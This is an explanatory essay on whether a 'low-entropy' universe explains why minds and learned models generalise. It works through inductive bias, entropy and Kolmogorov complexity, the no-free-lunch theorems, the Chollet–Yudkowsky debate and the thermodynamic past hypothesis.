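# Does low-entropy structure in the world explain why minds and learned models can predict and abstract?

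## What does the claim say, and what is a low-entropy world?

Generalisation is the step from cases a learner has met to cases it has not. A child who has seen a few dogs recognises the next one, and a neural network trained on a million labelled photographs labels new ones correctly. Philosophers have asked what justifies this step since David Hume raised the problem in the eighteenth century, and computer scientists ask why it works. One answer is that learners predict well because the world is orderly and they favour the same sort of order. In short, we live in a "low-entropy" universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used the phrase to defend the possibility of general intelligence.

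This answer addresses a difficulty about predicting from past cases. If the first swan someone sees is white, white is the best guess for the next swan's colour, but the next swan could be black without contradiction. In his essay *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky points out that deducing the colour would need a further premise, such as "all swans are the same colour", which one white swan does not establish.

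The same essay has a numerical version. An urn holds ten balls, some red and some white. A person draws three without putting them back, and all three are red. The chance that the fourth is red depends on what the person assumes about how the urn was filled. If it began with five balls of each colour, two red balls remain among seven, so the chance falls from 1/2 to 2/7. If someone picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and then made each ball red with that probability, three red balls are evidence that the number was high, and the chance rises from 1/2 to 4/5. If a monkey tossed in the balls one by one, each red with probability 1/4 whatever the others were, the chance stays at 1/4.

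An assumption of this sort is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave much the same definition in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins later broadened it. Some learners have a bias because they can represent only certain hypotheses. Others can represent almost anything but prefer the simpler hypotheses among those that fit the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls this a soft inductive bias. The term "bias" is neutral here. According to Yudkowsky, a bias speeds up learning if it concentrates probability on sequences of observations that actually occur. If it concentrates probability elsewhere, the learner learns slowly, not at all, or in the wrong direction. Whether a bias helps therefore depends on the world, and describing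 how well the two fit requires some measure of the world's order.

### Entropy, complexity and mutual information

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits that it takes to specify an outcome of a probability distribution. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

In *Entropy, and Short Codes*, Yudkowsky explains entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn an outcome under the best scheme of asking. Each answer counts as one bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Learning a single flip of the biased coin still takes one whole question, but asking about flips in pairs takes fewer than one question per flip. The question "Were both heads?" settles a pair 81 per cent of the time. With follow-up questions for the remaining cases, a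 pair takes 1.29 questions on average, or about 0.65 per flip, and longer blocks bring the figure down towards 0.47.

Entropy is a property of a source, not of a particular outcome. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of a source that can emit only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however long and intricate each message is. The corresponding measure for a single object is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500)` outputs a thousand alternating bits but has only 15 characters, or 120 bits at 8 bits per character.

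If a fair coin generates a string of 1,000 bits, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will produce it, because there are far fewer short programs than 1,000-bit strings. Programs of m bits or fewer can produce at most 2^m strings, so those of 980 bits or fewer can produce less than a millionth of all 1,000-bit strings.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, although a translator between two languages limits the difference to a constant that is the same for every string. No program can compute the complexity of every string, so a researcher who finds a short program has an upper bound but cannot in general know whether a shorter one exists. Grünwald and Vitányi show that if a source follows a simple, computable distribution, the expected complexity of its outputs is close to the source's entropy.

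Neither number settles whether one observation is a guide to another. Flips of the 90/10 coin have low entropy, yet a person who already knows the odds learns nothing about the next flip from the last. (A person who does not know the odds does learn something, because every flip is evidence about them.) The measure of how far one thing is a guide to another is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

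I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Yudkowsky's example in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* has a system X with eight equally likely states and a system Y with four. Identifying X's state takes 3 yes-or-no questions and identifying Y's takes 2, so identifying both takes 5 if the systems are unrelated. But if both are always in odd-numbered states or both in even-numbered ones, learning that X is in state 5 narrows Y to state 1 or 3, and one more question determines which. The pair then takes 4 questions, so the mutual information is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit. Each system alone is as disordered as possible, and all the order is in the relation between them. Mutual information is zero exactly when p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of states, which means the state of one system is no evidence about the state of the other. In a prediction problem, X is what the learner has observed and Y is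 what it has not.

### The claim

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, states the claim most plainly. A no-free-lunch theorem for learners proves that they all perform equally well on unseen cases when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. In the article's example, for every universe in which some action gains five dollars, there is another in which the same action loses five. The article accepts that this holds across "maximum-entropy universes" but replies that "we happen to live in a low-entropy universe", where things are far more ordered than they would be if every atom had a random position. The theorem therefore does not rule out a method that works in our universe.

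The article compares this with protein folding. Roughly speaking, nobody knows a fast general method for finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids, but living things use proteins that happen to fold reliably. The article concedes that some results of the same kind do constrain the actual world. Arbital's example is the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion.

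Yudkowsky applied the idea to minds in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers Chollet's denial that general intelligence exists. He describes systems that function well across many "structured low-entropy environments". He argues that people can work on the Moon, although natural selection never prepared them for it, because it has enough in common with the Earth. For example, the next electron an astronaut measures there has the same charge as the last. People would fail in a universe where the future had no compactly describable relation to the past.

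His coin example shows what reasoning would be like in such a universe. Someone who thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely will still give even odds on the next flip after seeing a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads followed by a tail was exactly as probable in advance as a thousand and one heads.

A "maximum-entropy universe" in this sense, or a patternless world, is one whose history is drawn uniformly at random from all possible histories. This distribution has the highest possible Shannon entropy, and almost every history has a Kolmogorov complexity close to the maximum. The mutual information between the observed and unobserved parts of the history is zero.

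All three measures give the same result for a patternless world. The meaning of "low-entropy" is less clear for our own world. Shannon entropy is a property of a distribution, and there is only one universe, so applying it here requires a distribution either over possible universes or over samples from this one, such as photographs, sentences or days of weather. Kolmogorov complexity applies directly to a single history. *Introduction to abstract entropy* similarly defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it uniquely, a definition that makes sense even without laws of physics. Arbital's mention of atoms also brings in thermodynamic entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with a system's large-scale state. Nothing so far connects that quantity to the others.

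For prediction to work, what a learner has observed must carry information about what it has not observed, and the connection must have a short description. Yudkowsky's wording about a compactly describable relation between past and future suggests this reading. Low total entropy does not matter here, because the two parity-linked systems each have maximum entropy and one still helps to predict the other.

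### The argument in four steps

As an explanation of why learners succeed, the claim comes to this:

1. In a patternless world, no learner beats chance on unseen cases, on average.
2. Our world has regularities, and they are of a particular kind.
3. Brains and trained models favour regularities of that kind.
4. This match explains why brains and trained models succeed.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, present the argument as a research programme. They derive a form of step 1 from the fact that random data do not compress, measure how much real datasets compress, and test whether language models assign higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions. They conclude that real data and neural networks are both biased towards low complexity, and that this allows one type of model to generalise across many fields.

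Step 1 has to be settled by proof. A learner would refute it by scoring above chance on unseen cases, averaged over all possible histories with equal weight, but not by getting lucky in one patternless world.

Step 2 is empirical and could be false. Photographs, prices and genomes might turn out to compress no better than coin flips, or each field might have its own kind of order, with so little in common that no single bias would suit them all. "A particular kind" therefore has to mean more than "not random". One candidate is that real data have short descriptions. Another is that the world divides into parts that depend on each other only weakly. The essay *Why does generalization work* offers a third, which is that large-scale quantities, such as the pressure in a room, sort a vast number of microscopic arrangements into a few classes. The essay also describes an imaginary universe that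 follows definite laws but looks random, with no such quantities for an observer to track. If such a universe is possible, a short description of the laws is not the kind of order that step 2 needs.

The third step claims that the learning algorithm has an implicit bias and that this bias is towards simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) separates these two claims for deep learning. The evidence would count against a simplicity bias if untrained networks gave complicated continuations of a sequence as much probability as simple ones, or if people chose a long rule as often as a short one when both fit what they had seen. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has a simplicity bias by that measure. An experimenter therefore has to fix the measure before looking at the learner, because otherwise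 step 3 is true of every predictor and so explains nothing.

Step 4 is a causal claim. It can be tested by holding the data fixed and changing the bias, or the reverse, and seeing whether performance depends on how well the two match. If a learner did just as well without the bias, or if the quantity of data accounted for most of its success, the explanation would be wrong or at least minor. The evidence must also avoid circular reasoning. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) infers from the success of networks on scientific problems that their biases capture something deep about the natural world. That may be a fair inference, but anyone who then uses the natural world's structure to explain that success needs separate evidence for the structure.

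### Necessary and sufficient structure

If step 1 is right, structure in the world is necessary for a learner to reliably beat chance. For Arbital's purpose, it is enough that our world has such structure, because the no free lunch theorems, which are about all possible worlds, then no longer stand in the way. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that the theorems do not stop designers from building a better predictor if they know that their algorithm's environment has a certain structure. This removes an obstacle but does not explain why any particular learner succeeds. The claim that structure is sufficient for success is much stronger, and a coin that alternates strictly between heads and tails is a counterexample to its simplest version.

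Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky uses in his reply to Chollet, gives the next flip of a coin a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads after M heads and N tails. It works well for a coin with fixed but unknown odds. On the sequence HTHTHT… it gives heads a probability of 2/3 after the first flip, and tails comes up. It gives even odds after two flips and 3/5 for heads after three, and tails comes up again. Its forecasts drift towards one half, and it never does better on any flip than a person who ignores the data, although a tiny program generates the whole sequence. A person watching the same coin would notice the alternation within a few flips. The sequence has the same structure for both learners, but only the person has a bias that can use it.

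Yudkowsky arranges predictors by how much structure they can use. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with that bias but can't learn about any other coin. Laplace's rule gets close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred flips of that coin, and would do equally well with a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. A person can also pick up repeating patterns such as HTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only converge to a one-in-three chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, at the far end, is an ideal method that gives each computable sequence a weight that shrinks exponentially with the length of the program for it. It would learn any sequence whose program is substantially shorter than the data available. According to Yudkowsky, none of these predictors has to do much worse than even odds if the world turns out to be patternless, so a predictor that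 can use more structure need not lose much accuracy. It does need far more computation, and no computer that anyone could build could run Solomonoff induction.

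## Could anything learn in a world without regularities?

We can prove step 1 of the argument, that no learner beats chance on unseen cases in a patternless world, by counting. There are 2⁴ = 16 functions that turn two bits into one, because each of the four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) has two possible outputs. Suppose each function is equally likely to be the true one, and a learner sees the outputs for 00, 01 and 10 but not for 11. There are eight possible combinations of those three outputs, and each is consistent with two functions.

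| Outputs for 00, 01, 10 | Function if 11 gives 0 | Function if 11 gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | AND |
| 0, 0, 1 | first bit AND NOT second | first bit |
| 0, 1, 0 | second bit AND NOT first | second bit |
| 0, 1, 1 | exclusive OR | OR |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither bit is 1 | the bits are equal |
| 1, 0, 1 | NOT second bit | first bit OR NOT second |
| 1, 1, 0 | NOT first bit | second bit OR NOT first |
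| 1, 1, 1 | not both bits are 1 | always 1 |

The two functions in each row agree on the three inputs the learner has seen and disagree on the fourth, so any guess is right for one function and wrong for the other. For example, after three zeros, a guess of 0 is right if the function is "always 0" and wrong if it is AND. A deterministic learner makes one fixed guess per row, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible learners, and each is right about exactly 8 of the 16 functions. Guessing by coin toss gives the same average.

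Many people would guess 0 in the first row because "always 0" seems simpler than AND. In the second row, the same preference for simplicity favours 1, because "first bit" is the shorter rule. This preference makes sense if simple functions are more common than complicated ones, but here they are not.

Learners also have the same distribution of errors across possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one, because each pattern of correct and incorrect predictions occurs in exactly one history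 for a given method. Choosing a different method can therefore change which histories are predicted well, but not how many.

### The general theorems

Schaffer proved the general result in 1994 and called it a conservation law for generalisation performance. David Wolpert had published an earlier version in 1992 and gave his best-known treatment in 1996. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's restatement, a learner receives n labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling the remaining inputs, where each label is 0 or 1. The rule's expected error on inputs outside the examples, averaged uniformly over all possible labellings of the inputs, is exactly 1/2. This holds for every learner and every n that leaves some inputs unseen, however often each input occurs. With C equally likely labels instead of two, the expected error is 1 − 1/C.

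Wolpert calls the error on inputs outside the examples off-training-set error. Excluding the examples matters because memory alone gives a learner an advantage on inputs it has already met. In the 16-function case, a learner that remembers three outputs and guesses the fourth averages 87.5 per cent correct across all four inputs. Most of learning theory counts every input, including the repeats, but the choice often makes little practical difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the gap between the two measures below about one in a million when inputs consist of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common and there are fewer than a million examples.

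The uniform average gives each possible labelling the same weight. This is equivalent to choosing every label separately with a fair coin, so of the labellings that fit the examples, half give any unseen input a 0 and half give it a 1. (If labels can be random, the average treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each input, with the same result.) The theorem also depends on scoring each prediction only as right or wrong. Under other scoring rules, some learners can do better than others even in a world without patterns.

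### Why random labels defeat a model of bounded size

An average leaves open what happens with one particular set of random labels. Goldblum and colleagues prove a result that covers almost all of them. If n data points have labels drawn uniformly at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c).

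Here CE(p) is the cross-entropy, the average of ln(1/p(y|x)) over the data, where p(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier that gives all C classes equal probability scores ln C, and a better one scores lower. K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

The inequality holds because any classifier can be used to compress labels. Arithmetic coding uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a label to which the classifier gave probability p, so all n labels take n × CE/ln 2 bits, plus at most two. Anyone who has the inputs can rebuild the labels from this code and a description of the classifier, which takes roughly K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) bits. Random labels almost never compress, so the code and the description together must take nearly n log₂ C bits, and the cross-entropy can't be low unless the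 description is long.

If there are 100 million random labels of two classes, and the classifier's shortest description is a million bits long, the classifier can reduce the loss by at most about 0.01 bits per label from the 1 bit per label that comes from guessing at even odds. Requiring near certainty by setting δ to one in a million adds only 20 bits to the limit on the total reduction. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a model can only record individual labels. A model of fixed size has limited room for this, so the reduction per label shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

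The bound places no useful limit on a model that is large compared with the data. A million-bit classifier could store 100,000 random labels in a table and reproduce them perfectly. But Wolpert's theorem implies that, on average, the table would not help predict the next label. Together, the two results rule out learning in a patternless world for both small and large models.

### Chollet's argument and the price of being able to learn

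François Chollet used the theorem against general intelligence in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In the passages quoted in MIRI's reply, he argued that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems, so intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He added that every intelligent system we know of is specialised, as Go programs are for playing Go and octopuses are for living as octopuses. He doubted that a human brain, with its built-in expectations of grasping hands and movable eyes, would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body.

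Yudkowsky replied that some problems are more general than others when compared by the worlds we might actually meet. He claimed that the predictors in his ranking, from the fixed 73 per cent rule up to Solomonoff induction, need not do much worse than even odds in a patternless world. We can check this by giving each predictor a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits whenever an outcome to which it gave probability p occurs. The table shows each predictor's expected total penalty over 1,000 flips, calculated from its rule, with lower totals being better.

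| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Strict alternation | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds every time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 73% heads every time | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 371 | 1,005 | 1,004 |

Laplace's rule loses about 5 bits on the coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, because it has to learn the bias from the flips. But it can also handle a 7 per cent coin, on which the fixed rule does far worse than someone who knows nothing. On the fair coin, which represents a patternless world, Laplace's rule loses only about 4 bits in 1,000 flips and 9 bits in a million, because its forecasts settle near one half. The fixed rule loses 0.17 bits on every flip. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore correct for Laplace's rule but not for the fixed rule, which loses more in a patternless world because it can't learn.

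No one can calculate a row for Solomonoff induction, but on a random sequence it loses at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence, because one of the programs it considers copies out whatever bits follow. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) estimates constants of around 100 to 500 bits for simple transformations of this sort. That loss is noticeable over 1,000 flips but negligible over a million. On the alternating sequence, Solomonoff induction loses roughly as many bits as there are in the shortest program for alternation, and then almost none.

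These losses do not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies only to whether guesses are right or wrong. All of these predictors guess wrong half the time on a fair coin.

Yudkowsky uses the same models to respond to the octopus example. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed rule and never adapt to eight arms. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That predictor initially gives heads a 73 per cent chance. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate falls to about 13 per cent, so it learns, but slowly. Yudkowsky considers it an empirical question which model fits the brain. He also points out that people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did.

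Chollet's inference from the theorem fails because the theorem averages over all possible problems, and nearly all of those are patternless ones that nobody needs to solve. His weaker point, that every intelligence is specialised for something, still holds, and Yudkowsky accepts that human intelligence is not completely general. The two disagree about how broad a class of problems human intelligence covers, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

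### Does the uniform average deserve any weight?

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution over problems. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms. In 1996, however, he argued that people who use a learning algorithm have no formal justification for it unless they can show that the real distribution of problems suits the algorithm.

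Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify starting from a uniform distribution, and that he has given no reason to do so. There is more than one way to be uniform, so choosing one is not a neutral expression of ignorance. Laplace's rule comes from treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, and after 1,000 heads in a row it gives the next flip a 1,001/1,002 chance of heads. Treating every sequence of flips as equally likely is also uniform, but it leaves the chance at 1/2. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, notes that a uniform distribution over infinite sequences assigns probability 1 to sequences that no program can generate, so anyone who adopts it is certain from the start that the world is irregular.

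Wolpert also argued that the uniform distribution is the average case. If we average uniformly over all possible distributions over problems, every algorithm again does equally well. But this assumes a uniform distribution over distributions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald raise the same objection to that assumption.

Evidence can sway someone who leans towards believing in a patternless world but isn't certain of it. A run of 1,000 heads has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ if all sequences are equally likely and 1/1,001 if all biases of the coin are equally likely. The run therefore favours the second hypothesis by a factor of more than 10²⁹⁸, which only someone completely certain of a patternless world could resist. It is not evidence against a world that was regular until today and becomes patternless tomorrow, which is where Hume's problem begins. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical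 Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption that all sequences are equally likely absurd for real cases, since it would leave every colour equally likely for the next raven after any number of black ones.

Another reason to ignore the uniform average when choosing between learners is that it cannot change which one should be expected to make fewer errors, even if it probably describes the world. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the world is patternless. All learners make equally many errors in a patternless world, on average, so any expected difference between two learners must come from the other 10 per cent. The patternless possibility makes that difference smaller but does not reverse it.

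A weaker theorem does not rely on an average. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers predictors that receive an endless sequence of bits and must guess each one in advance. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every predictor has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite guess, and the two never succeed on the same sequence. Each predictor succeeds on countably many sequences (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many, which is a larger infinity.

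Yet one of Belot's constructions supports Yudkowsky's view that some predictors are more general than others. Given any predictor and any countable list of further sequences, Belot constructs a new predictor that succeeds wherever the first did and on the whole list. The new predictor follows the original until it makes a mistake, switches to a method that looks for a match on the list, and switches back at the next mistake. If either method is eventually right about the sequence, the switching stops. Because the construction works on any predictor, including the new one, no predictor is the most general.

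The limit applies to regular worlds too, because every predictor that a computer can run fails in some of them. Given such a predictor, one can write a program that computes its next guess and outputs the opposite bit. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong, even though the sequence has a short description if the predictor has one. Solomonoff induction avoids this only because no computer can run it, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it.

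### What a non-uniform world leaves unexplained

Wolpert expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product over all possible functions. It multiplies the probability that the world presents each function by the algorithm's score on that function, then adds up the results. The probabilities depend only on the world, and the scores only on the algorithm. To perform well, an algorithm must score high on the functions that the world is likely to present.

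A learner's accuracy depends on which of the 16 functions are more likely. Suppose "always 0" and "always 1" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other fourteen functions share the remaining half equally. A learner that guesses the majority label among its three observations is right 71 per cent of the time. If the extra probability goes to AND and "not both bits are 1" instead, the fourth label usually differs from the majority of the first three, and the same learner is right only 29 per cent of the time.

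Both worlds have a Shannon entropy of 3.4 bits, compared with 4 for the uniform case, and the same mutual information, about 0.26 bits, between the three observed labels and the fourth. By these measures they are equally orderly, but the majority learner succeeds in the first and fails in the second. A learner that guesses the minority label would be right 71 per cent of the time in the second world, so neither world is harder than the other.

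Wolpert therefore insists that a world's being non-uniform is not by itself a reason to prefer a particular algorithm. Some non-uniform worlds do not even allow a free lunch, as Lattimore and Hutter also point out. Suppose there are four inputs, and the world contains only the eight functions that output 1 for an even number of them, all equally likely. This world has some pattern, since its entropy is 3 bits rather than the 4 bits of a uniform world. Yet a learner who knows any two of the outputs still has only even odds of guessing each of the others. The learner can predict the fourth output with certainty, but only after seeing the other three.

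Scientists often choose between candidate algorithms by cross-validation, setting aside part of the data and picking the candidate that makes the fewest errors on it. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the most errors. Averaged over all possible functions, the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs. Wolpert thinks that scientists' universal preference for cross-validation must reflect an assumption about the world, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down.

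Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this misdescribes how such methods work. In their view, many learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. The model may be a set of candidate rules or a prior distribution, and the user supplies it afresh for each problem. A method of this kind needs no general assumption about the universe. What one can ask is that it do well relative to the model it receives. For example, empirical risk minimisation picks whichever candidate rule makes the fewest errors on n training examples. If there are |F| candidates, its expected error is at most

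√(ln |F| / (2n))

above that of the best candidate. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this comes to 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for every distribution of data, so long as the training and test examples come independently from the same one. The reverse method, which picks the candidate with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar guarantee for cross-validation. They conclude that these methods are better justified than their opposites.

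The guarantee holds even in a patternless world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile this with the no-free-lunch theorem by showing that no candidate predicts well there. If there are enough examples for the guarantee to be meaningful, and inputs vary enough that few repeat, the best and worst candidates must both have expected error rates close to one half. Empirical risk minimisation still reliably finds the best candidate, but its predictions are hardly better than chance. Wolpert separately objects that such guarantees fix the true function and average over datasets, whereas a real learner has one dataset and does not know the function. Whether or not he is right, choosing well among candidates leads to good predictions only if at least one candidate is good, and that depends on the world.

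Lattimore and Hutter make the assumption about the world explicit by replacing the uniform average with a version of the weighting used in Solomonoff induction, which favours functions that a short program can compute. They first show that if inputs have n bits and the learner knows all but a fixed number k of the labels, some algorithm has an expected error below one half when n is large enough. In the proof, the algorithm guesses 1 whenever every known label is 1. The function that outputs 1 everywhere has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed level however large n becomes. A function with exceptions among the k unseen inputs needs a program that specifies where they are, so its weight shrinks towards zero as n grows.

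The paper calls this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only some improvement on chance. A second, stronger result concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. When only a small fraction θ of n inputs have known labels, the algorithm's error is at most about 2K/(nθ), ignoring some constants, where K is the complexity of the true function in bits. For a 500-bit function with a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, that limit is about 1 per cent.

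The second result requires a representative sample as well as a simple world. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, in order, and the true label is the first bit. A learner that favours simple functions and gets the labels of the first eight strings sees only zeros. The simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong about all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which labels the learner gets, it will very likely find the right function.

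Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. Wolpert replies that they have assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with no free lunch. He is right that their theorem depends on an assumption, but it is a specific one, that the functions we need to learn have short programs. This is more informative than the claim that our world is not uniform. However, no computer can run their algorithm exactly, so the theorem cannot by itself explain how brains and trained models succeed.

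The reply "Our world is not uniform" thus answers Chollet but doesn't explain why any learner does well. An explanation has to name the regularities, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that a single one lies behind every case. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who distinguished the claim that every inductive inference relies on some assumption from the claim that all inductive inferences rely on the same one. Only the first is obviously true. A weather forecaster and a doctor may depend on regularities that have little in common. In that case, "low-entropy universe" would be a name for many separate facts, unless something about the universe explains them together.

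## Does the universe's low-entropy beginning supply the regularities?

Cosmologists think that the universe's thermodynamic entropy was extremely low soon after the Big Bang, and many physicists and philosophers trace the difference between past and future to that beginning. The low-entropy beginning also helps to explain why learners exist and have evidence to learn from. But it only partly explains why learning works, because many of the regularities that they learn would hold without it.

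### Counting arrangements

A microstate of a system is the exact position and velocity of every particle in it. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look the same to an observer who can measure only large-scale quantities, such as temperature and density. The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann defined a system's entropy as

S = k log W,

where W is the number of microstates in the system's current macrostate, and k is a constant that sets the units.

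Suppose a box holds 100 molecules, and an observer can tell only how many are in the left half. If we ignore everything except which half each molecule is in, only one arrangement has all of them on the left, so the entropy is zero. About 2.4 × 10²³ arrangements have 25 on the left, for an entropy of 77.7 bits, and about 10²⁹ have 50 on the left, for 96.3 bits. If the molecules start on the left and wander at random, the box soon has about 50 on each side, because nearly all arrangements are close to an even split. The box is then at equilibrium, with its entropy about as high as it can go. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system tends to rise in the same way on a large scale.

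Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, relate Boltzmann entropy to Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity. If every microstate in a macrostate is equally likely, the Shannon entropy of the microstate equals the Boltzmann entropy. In a large system, a typical microstate also has a Kolmogorov complexity close to that value. If someone learns the exact microstate, their uncertainty, and so the Shannon entropy, falls to zero, but the Boltzmann entropy stays the same because it depends only on how many microstates share the macrostate.

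### Patternless worlds and equilibrium worlds

A gas can have maximum entropy and still be easy to predict. Suppose a box of gas at equilibrium holds 10²² molecules, about as many as in a large glass of air. Recording which half of the box each molecule is in takes about 10²² bits, the maximum possible, and knowing where all the others are doesn't help predict where the next one is. Yet the number in the left half typically differs from an even split by only about one part in 100 billion, and the gas will have the same temperature and density tomorrow as it does today.

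"Maximum-entropy universe" can therefore mean either a patternless world, which almost certainly breaks every law of physics, or an equilibrium world, which obeys our laws but no longer changes on large scales. Unlike a patternless world, an equilibrium world still has regularities. Its electrons all have the same charge, and its energy is conserved. A molecule in the left half of a box is very likely to be there a microsecond later, because it moves less than a millimetre in that time.

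Some averages would be steady even in a patternless world, just as a million tosses of a fair coin give close to 500,000 heads. But anyone who knew the probabilities from which that world's history was drawn could calculate these averages in advance and would learn nothing by measuring them. At equilibrium, however, a measurement is informative, because the temperature could have been almost anything and one reading gives it for every other place and time.

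Arbital's reply to the no-free-lunch theorem confuses the contrast between lawful and lawless worlds with the contrast between low-entropy and equilibrium worlds. Laws are enough to escape the theorem, but Arbital compares our universe with one where every atom has a random position, which is closer to an equilibrium world. Prediction can beat chance there too. If Yudkowsky's astronaut could exist in that world, they could still rely on the next electron having the same charge as the others.

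### Free energy

Organisms and computers need free energy, which is energy that can still do work because it has not yet spread out evenly, so neither exists in a world at equilibrium. The usual explanation for why our world has plenty of free energy is the past hypothesis, the postulate that the universe began in a state of very low thermodynamic entropy.

On his podcast *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll estimates the entropy of the part of the universe that we can now observe, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. He puts it at about 10¹⁰ during inflation, a burst of expansion that may have happened in the first fraction of a second, although he says 10 or 10²⁰ would also be possible. It was about 10⁸⁸ once hot particles filled space, is about 10¹⁰³ today, and should reach about 10¹²² in the far future. Most of today's entropy is in the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies.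 One black hole with the mass of a million suns has an entropy of about 10⁹⁰, more than all the particles in this part of the universe had before any black holes formed.

The early universe was a smooth, hot gas. Carroll counts this smoothness as low entropy because gravity was strong, so matter had far more ways to be clumped than to be smooth. The gas looks like equilibrium because a smooth spread has the highest entropy in a box of air, where the gravity between molecules is negligible.

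Gravity pulled matter together into stars, and the Sun is now a hot spot in a cold sky. For every photon of sunlight the Earth receives, it emits about 20 infrared photons, which together carry roughly the same energy but about 20 times the entropy. Living things can build and maintain their own order because the exchange as a whole raises the universe's entropy. This does not explain why life arises, since the Moon also receives sunlight and has apparently produced no life.

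### Why records are of the past

Learners also need evidence about other times, and most detailed evidence is about the past. A footprint shows that somebody walked along a beach, but nothing on the beach shows in similar detail who will walk there tomorrow. The fundamental laws are almost entirely symmetric in time, so they can't explain this difference on their own. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer explain it by adding to the laws the past hypothesis and a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with it.

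According to Albert, to read a record is to infer what happened between two times from the conditions at both. Stradis gives the example of a footprint in sand in *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis*. The print is evidence that someone walked there only if the sand was smooth beforehand, because otherwise the print might already have been there. Albert calls the smooth sand a ready state. A photograph might show that the sand was smooth, but the photograph is reliable only if its paper was blank beforehand. Each record depends on an earlier ready state, and the chain ends with the initial state of the universe, which Albert calls the "mother of all ready states".

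Albert thinks that natural selection and experience have given living things a rough sensitivity to the consequences of the past hypothesis, so nobody has to reason this way consciously. For example, someone who finds a half-melted block of ice in a warm room assumes that it was less melted ten minutes ago. Loewer adds that the low-entropy start restricts the past more than anything restricts the future, so there are fewer likely large-scale pasts than likely large-scale futures given the world's present state.

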